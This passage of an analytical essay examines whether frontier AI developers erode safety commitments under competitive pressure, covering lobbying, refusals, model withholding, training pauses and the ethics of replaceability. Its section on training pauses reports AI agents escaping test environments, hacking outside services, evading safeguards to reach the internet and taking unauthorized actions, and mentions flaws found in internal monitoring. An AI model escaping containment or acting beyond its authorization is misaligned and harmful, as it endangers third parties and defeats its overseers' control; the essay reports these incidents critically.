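- Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
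- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

The last weakness in the list matters most for the ceiling argument. A weak rule may be a useful start if an agency can tighten it. But a weak rule that overrides state law and that only Congress can change could delay stronger rules for years, during which Anthropic expects AI to improve very quickly.

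Anthropic's accounts of the draft are hard to reconcile. In October, a spokesperson told *Politico* that the draft represented a framework Anthropic had promoted since June, and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Cimino described it as a partial translation of that framework and said that ideas about pacing were too new to include. By December, Amodei was saying that it had never been a serious attempt to pass a law. A company can support a set of policies without pushing a particular text, but congressional staff who received the draft in September had little reason not to treat it as a request. Mowshowitz argues that a circulated bill shows what a company is asking for and can become the starting point for negotiation.

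Cimino made some concessions. He agreed to revise the language on state law to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut a model down. He accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold, and that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the court procedure to emergency powers over workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replied that workplace officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, which is closer to what the critics want.

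The pressure continued after October. According to 华尔街见闻, Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about AI legislation, but that the company now had to be judged by its actions. Amodei replied that Anthropic would support all five elements of the legislation he had proposed in his November essay. He also said that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states, according to the full text in 凤凰网科技.

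So the draft did not become a ceiling in its first two months. Safety advocates objected within days, and Anthropic ended up publicly committed to more than it had offered Congress. A norm that people enforce this vigorously has not worn away, but they could enforce it only because somebody leaked the text. If the draft had stayed private, lawmakers might have concluded that even the most safety-minded developer wanted no more than this.

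### Small steps

A developer can also give up a norm gradually, through changes that are each too small to provoke a refusal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened at NASA. From 1981, engineers found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters. Each time a shuttle returned safely, some damage seemed more acceptable, and engineers judged later damage against what they had already accepted. In January 1986, a seal failed and the Challenger broke apart. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

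People inside an organization can underestimate how much a series of small concessions gives up. If each of ten concessions gives up a tenth of what remains of a standard, no single step looks dramatic, but only about 35% of the original standard is left.

Anthropic's fundraising may be an example. Amodei had written in 2024 that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which *Wired* obtained, he said that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the prospect of further investment could give such investors some soft power. He proposed taking what the company could get without conditions and to "hold firm if they ask". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, though this doesn't show that Qatar gained any influence. The plan is time-inconsistent in Kydland and Prescott's sense, because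 refusing investors' requests becomes harder as a company grows used to their money.

Anthropic has also shown restraint at times. It refused the Pentagon's terms despite the consequences, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it delayed training a model. Some of its policy changes have tightened its rules, such as the one in April 2026 that let its Trust request an outside review. A developer whose norms were simply wearing away would be unlikely to do these things, but they don't show that Anthropic has kept all its earlier limits.

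Small steps can also build trust. Schelling imagined two people who would each give a large sum to charity if the other did, but neither wants to pay first. If they split the gift into many small payments, each risks little by starting and can stop if the other doesn't pay. Zarkesh called OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity losses an olive branch, and it could work as a small first step of this kind.

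To detect drift, an outsider has to compare a developer's current policy with its first one, not just with the previous version. Anthropic makes this possible by keeping old versions of its policy public.

### Reasons to stay in

People who profit from a company have a reason to conclude that it should continue, and this can bias them even if they are honest. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a lawsuit over a road accident and had them bargain, one for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. 28% of the pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles before reading the file, compared with only 6% when they learned their roles afterward. Both groups had the same facts and incentives, so the difference came from knowing which side they were on as they read the evidence.

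Anthropic employees who consider whether the company should be in the race have already chosen to work there, and many own shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, had spent a total of three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He said both companies put beating each other and their global competitors ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2026). But someone who has just resigned also has a decision to justify, and critics of AI companies can gain status by condemning them.

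Outsiders with no money at stake are a better check, and they disagree. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's February revision at first but later viewed it more favorably. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, sees it as a commercial signal that the company is "open for business" and says that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety". If Khlaaf is right that safety was only a veneer, there was little commitment to wear away. Some disinterested people accept Anthropic's reasons, so the company could believe them without being biased, though bias may explain why so few people inside seem to doubt them.

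### An excuse open to everyone

Almost any developer can name a rival it considers more dangerous, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both did. A norm against racing that exempts the safest developer restrains nobody if each developer decides for itself whether it qualifies.

Honest mistakes are enough to cause this problem. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several people can take a risky action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose five developers should all stay out of a race, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is the exception. The chance that at least one enters is 67%.

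A developer that claims to be the safest may be right, even though every developer can use the same excuse. Patients face a similar problem, since a good surgeon and a fraud can both claim to be the best person to operate. They still have surgery, but they rely on licenses and records that the surgeon doesn't control. The equivalent for AI would be an outside body that compares developers' precautions and has the power to stop even the best of them. Without one, a developer's sincere belief that it is the safest is weak evidence that it should proceed.

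If developers are sincere when they say they are forced to race, they should welcome an offer to slow down together. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September call for pacing. A favorable response is easy to give, so this is only weak evidence that they would accept a binding limit.

### The MisAnthropic statement

On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short text declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories object to what they call the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety organized the campaign and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

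Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organizers' three charges against Anthropic: that the company warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The first charge fits Anthropic's own filings. Amodei's argument that the danger depends on how developers build AI is a reasonable defense of building it carefully, but a weaker defense of trying to build it first.

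On the second charge, the statement's word "quietly" is unfair to the February revision. Anthropic announced that change and explained its reasons at length. The word better describes the October 2024 exception for competitors, which Anthropic put in a footnote.

The draft bill gives the third charge some support. But if Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic has also spent money and time promoting state laws stronger than SB 53, which is hard to explain as an effort to weaken regulation.

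The signatories include Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognize the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for the world.

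This breadth makes the statement better evidence of distrust than of what Anthropic should do differently. Someone who thinks the company exaggerates the danger to win favorable rules can sign it, and so can someone who thinks the company understates the danger. The signatories don't ask for any specific change, so Anthropic could not satisfy them by making one. Still, a company that hopes to lead by example needs people to believe it is sincere, and people from opposing camps publicly denied that Anthropic is.

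Anthropic had answered similar criticism when Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Independent graders rank Anthropic first. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper describes as setting out when to slow development. But by then the policy required the company to delay in only a few cases, so citing it as a defense could mislead the public about how much it requires.

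Another objection to the statement is that if a company that makes promises and revises them draws more criticism than one that never made any, developers will learn to promise nothing. The organizers answer that Anthropic is unique in presenting itself as a safety company and benefits from doing so. Research on hypocrisy partly supports both sides. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people dislike hypocrites mainly because condemning a practice falsely implies that one avoids it. People were more forgiving of those who condemned a practice but admitted doing it themselves. This suggests that Anthropic draws more criticism for its earlier reputation than for its present conduct, and that it can reduce that criticism by being open about what it no longer promises.

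### Telling erosion from revision

In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish between disputes over when an international norm applies and disputes over whether it is right at all. Arguing about when a norm applies can strengthen it by making it clearer, while arguing that it is wrong is more likely to destroy it.

Anthropic's 2024 exception for competitors concerned when the duty to pause applied. By 2026, the company's leaders were questioning the duty itself. Jared Kaplan said that stopping would not help anyone, and Amodei wrote that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland quotes. By this standard, the norm that a developer should stop by itself when its safeguards fall behind has eroded, at least at Anthropic. Over the same period, the norm that developers should describe the risks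 of their models and let outsiders check them has become more demanding.

The table lists observations that would help to tell the two apart in future cases.

| Concern | A sign of erosion | A sign of sensible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The developer drops a promise shortly before it becomes costly | It keeps a promise after it has become costly |
| Ceiling | Rivals or lawmakers cite the change when they weaken their own rules | Rivals adopt the new duties that came with the change |
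| Small steps | Nearly every change loosens the policy | Some changes tighten it, and certain limits never move |
| Bias | Only people with a stake accept the reasons | Informed outsiders accept them too |
| Excuse | The developer decides for itself that it is safe enough | An outside body decides and can stop it |

A developer can make the first of these tests easier to apply by writing down in advance what would justify changing a rule. Anthropic did this in 2023 with its exception for an extreme emergency. It later dropped its commitment to pause, largely because of competitors and before such an emergency had arisen, so that change looks more like erosion. Anthropic also found from experience after 2023 that its thresholds were hard to apply, and revising the policy for that reason is much easier to accept as learning.

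Anthropic's promise to back stronger laws will be another test. If Congress takes up a bill with all five of Amodei's elements, the company will have to support it while some of its customers, investors and competitors oppose it. Doing so would restore more trust than publishing another essay.

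## What happened when developers refused or held back?

People who defend taking part in the race predict that when a careful developer refuses to do something, a less careful one will do it instead. Since 2018, AI companies have turned down contracts, held back products and delayed training often enough to allow at least a rough test of this prediction. The cases differ in what the developer lost by refusing, who took its place, whether rivals followed its example and how long the refusal lasted.

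### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage with AI, and it hired Google to help. In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google told its staff in June that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A few days later it published AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

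Maven was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, but leaked emails showed that executives expected it to grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

Palantir took over much of Google's work on Maven and in 2024 won a contract for it worth up to $480 million. The Pentagon raised that ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later. Within months of Google's decision to stop, Microsoft's president and Amazon's chief executive said publicly that their companies would keep working for the military.

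Google's pledge on weapons lasted six years and eight months, until February 2025, but Google had begun returning to military work before then. In 2022 it won a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon had a new AI platform for its staff, and Google's Gemini models were the first offered on it.

The protest may have influenced the Pentagon, which adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 after an advisory board spent more than a year drafting them. It also kept Google's engineers off Maven, as the protesters had asked. But there is no sign that it slowed Maven much.

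### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the only two uses of AI the company excluded: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not refuse military work in general. According to an analysis from Fudan University, it introduced special Claude models for national security customers in June 2025, and Claude then became the first frontier model authorized for the American government's classified networks. The analysis argues that the two limits served as a protective layer around a deep relationship with the military.

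When Anthropic refused to drop the limits in February 2026, the government did much more than cancel a contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three measures that President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, took on February 27 and March 3. They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

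Rival developers were ready to supply the Pentagon instead. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the government's action, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the contract allowed all lawful uses, and critics thought the limits added little to existing law. After several days of protest from users and staff, OpenAI added wording against deliberately using its models to spy on Americans.

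No other developer turned down the Pentagon's business in support of Anthropic. But hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic's two limits, and some supported the company in court. Anthropic's refusal may also have led OpenAI to ask for more than it otherwise would have, since OpenAI had to explain to its own employees who had signed the letter why it was making a deal. If so, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic but had to accept slightly stricter terms from OpenAI than it otherwise would have.

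Replacing Claude itself was harder. The president's order gave the military six months to phase it out. The United States went to war with Iran the day after the order, and press reports say that Claude was still running inside Maven, by then a Palantir system. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a security risk. Judge Rita Lin thought this was inconsistent with any real fear that Anthropic would sabotage the military's software.

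The legal dispute has had a split result because the government relied on two different laws. Anthropic sued in California on March 9. The court suspended the directives and one of the two designations later that month, and the government appealed, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the suspended designation was unlawful.

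In April, a separate appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, although it expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court ruled for the government on September 25, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) gives the vote as two to one. The decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. These restrictions are narrower than a ban on all business with contractors. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

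The lost contract was worth $200 million, about what Anthropic was earning every day by the third quarter of 2026. The company told the court in March that the wider ban could cost it billions of dollars in sales that year. Its revenue still grew quickly, but nobody knows how much it would have earned without the dispute.

The refusal also brought in customers. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after the president's order, while some ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions in protest. This somewhat supports Amodei's idea that the public can reward good conduct. However, the reward came from a public fight with the government, and few safety decisions attract that much attention.

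### Models kept from the public

OpenAI made the first well-known decision to hold back a language model. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. That August, two recent graduates released a model about the size of the full GPT-2, which they had built with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company gave up little by waiting nine months, as GPT-2 was not yet a product.

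Anthropic lost much more by holding back in 2022. It had a working chatbot by that summer and kept it private, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, less than a year after training the first version. OpenAI still leads among consumers, probably in part because of this delay.

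Google also held back. It showed its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but didn't offer it to the public, mainly because it worried about false or offensive answers and the damage they might do to its reputation. Two of the chatbot's leading engineers left and founded Character.AI, and Google later paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back. After ChatGPT appeared, Google hurried to announce a competitor within about ten weeks.

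At least two companies were holding back in 2022, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led both to stop. Race models with several players predict that restraint will fail in this way. Neither company had an agreement with OpenAI or any assurance about its plans. Anthropic kept its chatbot secret from the public, but OpenAI's leaders reportedly heard about the work and rushed ChatGPT out because of it.

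The delay may still have helped. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer, ChatGPT might have appeared even sooner, starting the race a few months earlier. But if OpenAI's leaders were reacting to a competitor they expected to launch soon, a clear public promise not to launch might have achieved more than a private decision to wait.

Anthropic next held back a major product in 2026. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, the company first had its Mythos-class models in February and didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them, while Anthropic built stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

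No rival filled this gap immediately. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, the downloadable Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Mythos was created and four months after its general release, which gave the partners a considerable head start on attackers who would later use GLM-5.3. The Mythos delay was therefore more useful than the one in 2022, when Anthropic held back a chatbot but nobody could use the extra time to prepare for a specific danger.

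OpenAI took a similar step in August, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this might have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns, although Anthropic had already held back Mythos for the same reason. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example. But its model had similar abilities and the government was paying attention, so it might have slowed the release anyway.

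In late September, OpenAI held back another version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but also more likely to do things nobody had authorized. Customers would have noticed this defect, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix it.

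### Pauses in training after accidents

A developer that delays a release can keep improving the model, or use it to improve the next one. Delaying training sets it back more. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the summer of 2026, after their own AI agents had attacked other people's computers.

In July, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks. In mid-August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, but smaller runs continued.

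Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July. It paused some of its hacking tests and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work. By the start of September, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed.

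Probably neither company paused because the other had. Each was responding to its own accidents, and the pauses overlapped. But rivalry may have influenced Anthropic's disclosure of its pause, which came about two weeks after OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter on pacing that more than 1,100 AI employees had signed that summer.

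The pauses gave both companies time to build better controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes and stops the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in time. Anthropic built a similar system and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

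OpenAI paused model training again in September, its second such halt in three months according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause to an internal model that got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI announced the pause on a Friday evening, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

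This pause lasted only 11 days, ending on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so it began several days before the announcement. OpenAI used the time to block internet access during training and to have teams of AI agents try to break out. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. They also found one in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use, so the pause made some other companies' software safer too.

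OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes. The US government didn't press other developers to pause either. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

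Neither company seems to have lost much by these pauses. OpenAI's revenue stalled later in the fall, but reports attributed this to the cool reception for GPT-6.2, not the 11-day pause. A short pause after an accident may even save a company money if it prevents a worse accident. These pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would stop when stopping was very expensive.

### Anthropic's delay in November

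Anthropic's latest delay is different because no accident forced it. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the reason for the delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

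The company wants to use the time to make its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from model development to safety and security work. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If these moves last, they could matter more than the six-week pause, because those people will not be making models more capable when training resumes.

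The delay is limited in scope and effect. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller research projects are continuing and will allow Anthropic to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic still sells its existing models, including two released on November 9. Lifland estimates, as described earlier, that a delay like this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

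Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for catching misuse, and limited how widely its own staff could use one model. Its 14-day waiting period is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He could have adopted the longer period at Anthropic immediately, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much delay he thinks the company can accept on its own.

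Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but one morning's share price isn't enough to show why. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought that customers would value a more secure model. They also had other news to consider. Nolan notes that rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, and on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

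Anthropic had also finished selling $81 billion of shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so a bad reaction to the delay could not have lowered the price it received. But a newly listed company has reason to avoid disappointing its shareholders, and Amodei told Anthropic's shareholders that the delay might grow longer.

Critics were less impressed than investors. Some had spent the fall arguing that Anthropic was bringing the industry closer to AI that improves itself, and a six-week delay doesn't end that work. OpenAI responded later the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but argued that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically pointed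 out that Altman runs one of the companies that could slow AI progress.

It is too early to tell whether any rival will match the delay. Within hours, OpenAI agreed with much of what Anthropic said, but agreeing did not require it to delay anything. Developers plan their large training runs months ahead, so a change in those plans would not be visible by early December.

### People who resigned

An employee who resigns gives up much more, relative to what they have, than a company that delays a model. The company usually loses less from the resignation than the employee does, because it can hire somebody else. Resignations have therefore had the most effect when the person who left revealed something or refused the company something it needed.

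Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is the best example. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox reported this in May, OpenAI apologized, released former employees from the agreements and let them keep their shares. In July, Anthropic said it would stop enforcing similar clauses in some of its own severance agreements. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used.

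Jan Leike resigned the same month that Vox published its story. He had helped lead the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team anyway, and within two weeks Leike joined Anthropic, another frontier developer. His departure may have put some pressure on OpenAI, but it didn't reduce the number of people working for companies in the race.

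Employees have also resigned over military work. About a dozen left Google in 2018 as part of a much larger protest, so it is hard to tell how much their resignations added to the petition. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware, resigned in March 2026 because of its Pentagon deal. OpenAI had already strengthened the deal's wording on surveillance, and it kept the contract.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew attention to the argument that the company puts beating its rivals ahead of safety. Coxon later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people at the protest called for a ban on AI that improves itself. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the 14-day wait and proposed a longer one for the whole industry. Nolan presents the proposal as an attempt to address such concerns.

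But Coxon was one of many people pressing Anthropic on this point, and Amodei had been calling for a slower race since September. No good evidence shows that the resignation by itself caused any of the company's decisions. The resignation did make it harder for Anthropic to claim that only outsiders who misunderstood the company were worried. That effect depended on Coxon having worked there, so people who refuse to join an AI company can't easily produce it.

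### Comparing the cases

The table sets out the companies' decisions. It leaves out the individual resignations, because their costs fell mainly on the people who left.

| Decision | Main cost | Who filled the gap | Did rivals follow? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Maven, 2018 | A contract that later grew very large | Palantir and others | No | Pledge lasted nearly seven years |
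| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019 | Very little | Two graduates | No clear case | Nine months |
| Anthropic withholds its chatbot, 2022 | Probably an early lead among consumers | OpenAI | No | Less than a year |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | A $200 million contract and lasting restrictions | OpenAI and xAI | No, but OpenAI announced similar limits | Nine months so far |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, 2026 | Part of its lead | Nobody at first | OpenAI slowed Astra | Four months |
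| OpenAI pauses training, summer and September 2026 | A few weeks of some training | Nobody obvious | Anthropic also paused some training in the summer | Two weeks, then 11 days |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks on one model | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Until January or later |

Rivals replaced a developer fastest when they already had a similar product and a customer was waiting. In 2026 the Pentagon announced a new supplier within hours, and in 2022 OpenAI's release was enough to give the public a chatbot. Palantir also took over the refused Maven work, although it took longer to build up the business. In these cases, the defenders' prediction was mostly right.

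The prediction that rivals speed up when one developer holds back was less accurate when the developer held back because of a danger that its rivals also faced. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed the release of models that were good at hacking, and both stopped some training after their agents attacked outsiders. Neither took obvious advantage of the other's pause. Their shared fear of accidents could explain this without any influence between them, but one developer's restraint still doesn't always lead another to speed up.

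A replacement may also do the job differently. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's business but had to defend its terms in public, and the Pentagon still wanted Claude afterward. The copy of GPT-2 came with no restrictions. Judging what a refusal achieved requires comparing the replacement's product and terms with what the first company would have supplied, but in most of these cases outsiders don't know enough about either.

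Developers gained commercially from decisions the public could easily understand. Anthropic gained users by defying the Pentagon, and its shares rose after the November delay. It gained no similar reward for withholding its chatbot in 2022, because almost nobody knew the chatbot existed. A developer that wants the market to reward its caution therefore has to publicize what it gives up, which also makes its motives look more suspicious.

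We can learn very little even from counting who followed whom. Leaving out the November delay, rivals did something similar in at most two of six cases. If the six cases were independent and drawn at random, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 78%, but they are neither. Anthropic or OpenAI made five of the six decisions, and most of the recent ones came from the same few months of accidents and public pressure.

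The publicly known cases are also a biased sample. Companies announce refusals that make them look good and may never mention a product they quietly abandoned. If every developer decided against building something dangerous, the decision would probably not make the news. This would make it seem that rivals step in after a refusal more often than they do. Companies also have little reason to reveal the times they considered holding back but went ahead, so restraint may look more common than it is.

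No leading developer has yet stopped its frontier research for long enough to give its rivals a large advantage. The training pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks and covered only part of each company's work, so they can't show whether rivals would slow down, carry on or speed up if a leading developer stopped for a year.

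## Does it matter morally that someone else would do it anyway?

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work, and his family is suffering as a result. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no scruples who will speed it up.

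If only results count, George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so another chemist's eagerness becomes a reason for George to drop the convictions he has built his life around. He would then lose what Williams called integrity, the connection between a person's actions and their deepest commitments.

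Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can reply that George serves his convictions best by taking the job and working slowly. This reply treats his opposition to chemical weapons as a goal for the world, while Williams understood it as a limit on what George himself will do. A company's ideals can be ambiguous in the same way. A developer whose ideal is that the world should avoid an AI catastrophe can justify building dangerous AI whenever that lowers the total risk, but a developer whose ideal is never to build something that might kill everyone can't justify it on those grounds.

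George's situation also differs from a new AI developer's because the laboratory has only one vacancy, so he keeps the keener chemist out by filling it. A new developer doesn't automatically keep anyone out, and replaces a rival only if it gets something the rival would otherwise have got. An engineer who takes a job at an existing company is closer to George, although the company may hire both candidates, or the rejected one may join a competitor.

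### When replaceability is a good excuse

Somebody would always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, but the philosopher Jonathan Glover observes that few people would accept "someone else will do it" as an excuse for taking such a job (2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*). Yet the excuse is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their results. Glover distinguishes it from the excuse that a person's share of a large harm is too small to matter.

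Glover tests the second excuse by imagining 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of each villager's hunger, which adds up to the harm of stealing one whole lunch.

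The same reasoning applies to staff at a large AI company. Suppose 5,000 employees together raise the chance of a disaster that kills eight billion people by one percentage point. On average, that is 80 million deaths, or 16,000 per employee, though none of them would notice their own contribution. If the company instead lowers the risk by a point, each employee can claim the same share of the benefit. So the smallness of an employee's share doesn't excuse adding to the risk, nor is it a reason to avoid joining a company that would reduce it.

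Some harms have a sharp threshold. A vote changes the result of an election only if the election is decided by one vote. The contest to build the first powerful AI resembles an election, because only one developer can be first. The speed of the race is more like the beans, since every bit of extra pressure adds something. A developer with no chance of winning can therefore have no effect on who wins and still share responsibility for how much the winner hurries.

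Glover accepts the first excuse when the results would be the same, but argues that people usually overlook some of them. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for useful research instead, while the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. A refusal on principle can influence colleagues, and the scientist can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive people for years, and the habit of deceiving may spread to the rest of their life. Small effects can also spiral, as when each person who sells a falling currency gives others a reason to sell.

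Sometimes these effects favor taking the job, as in Glover's example of a scientist with a large family, no influence and almost no chance of other work. Replaceability is a weaker excuse for a frontier developer, which is in nearly the opposite position because its decisions make news and its staff could easily find other jobs. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within hours, but Anthropic's refusal still put OpenAI under pressure to defend its terms.

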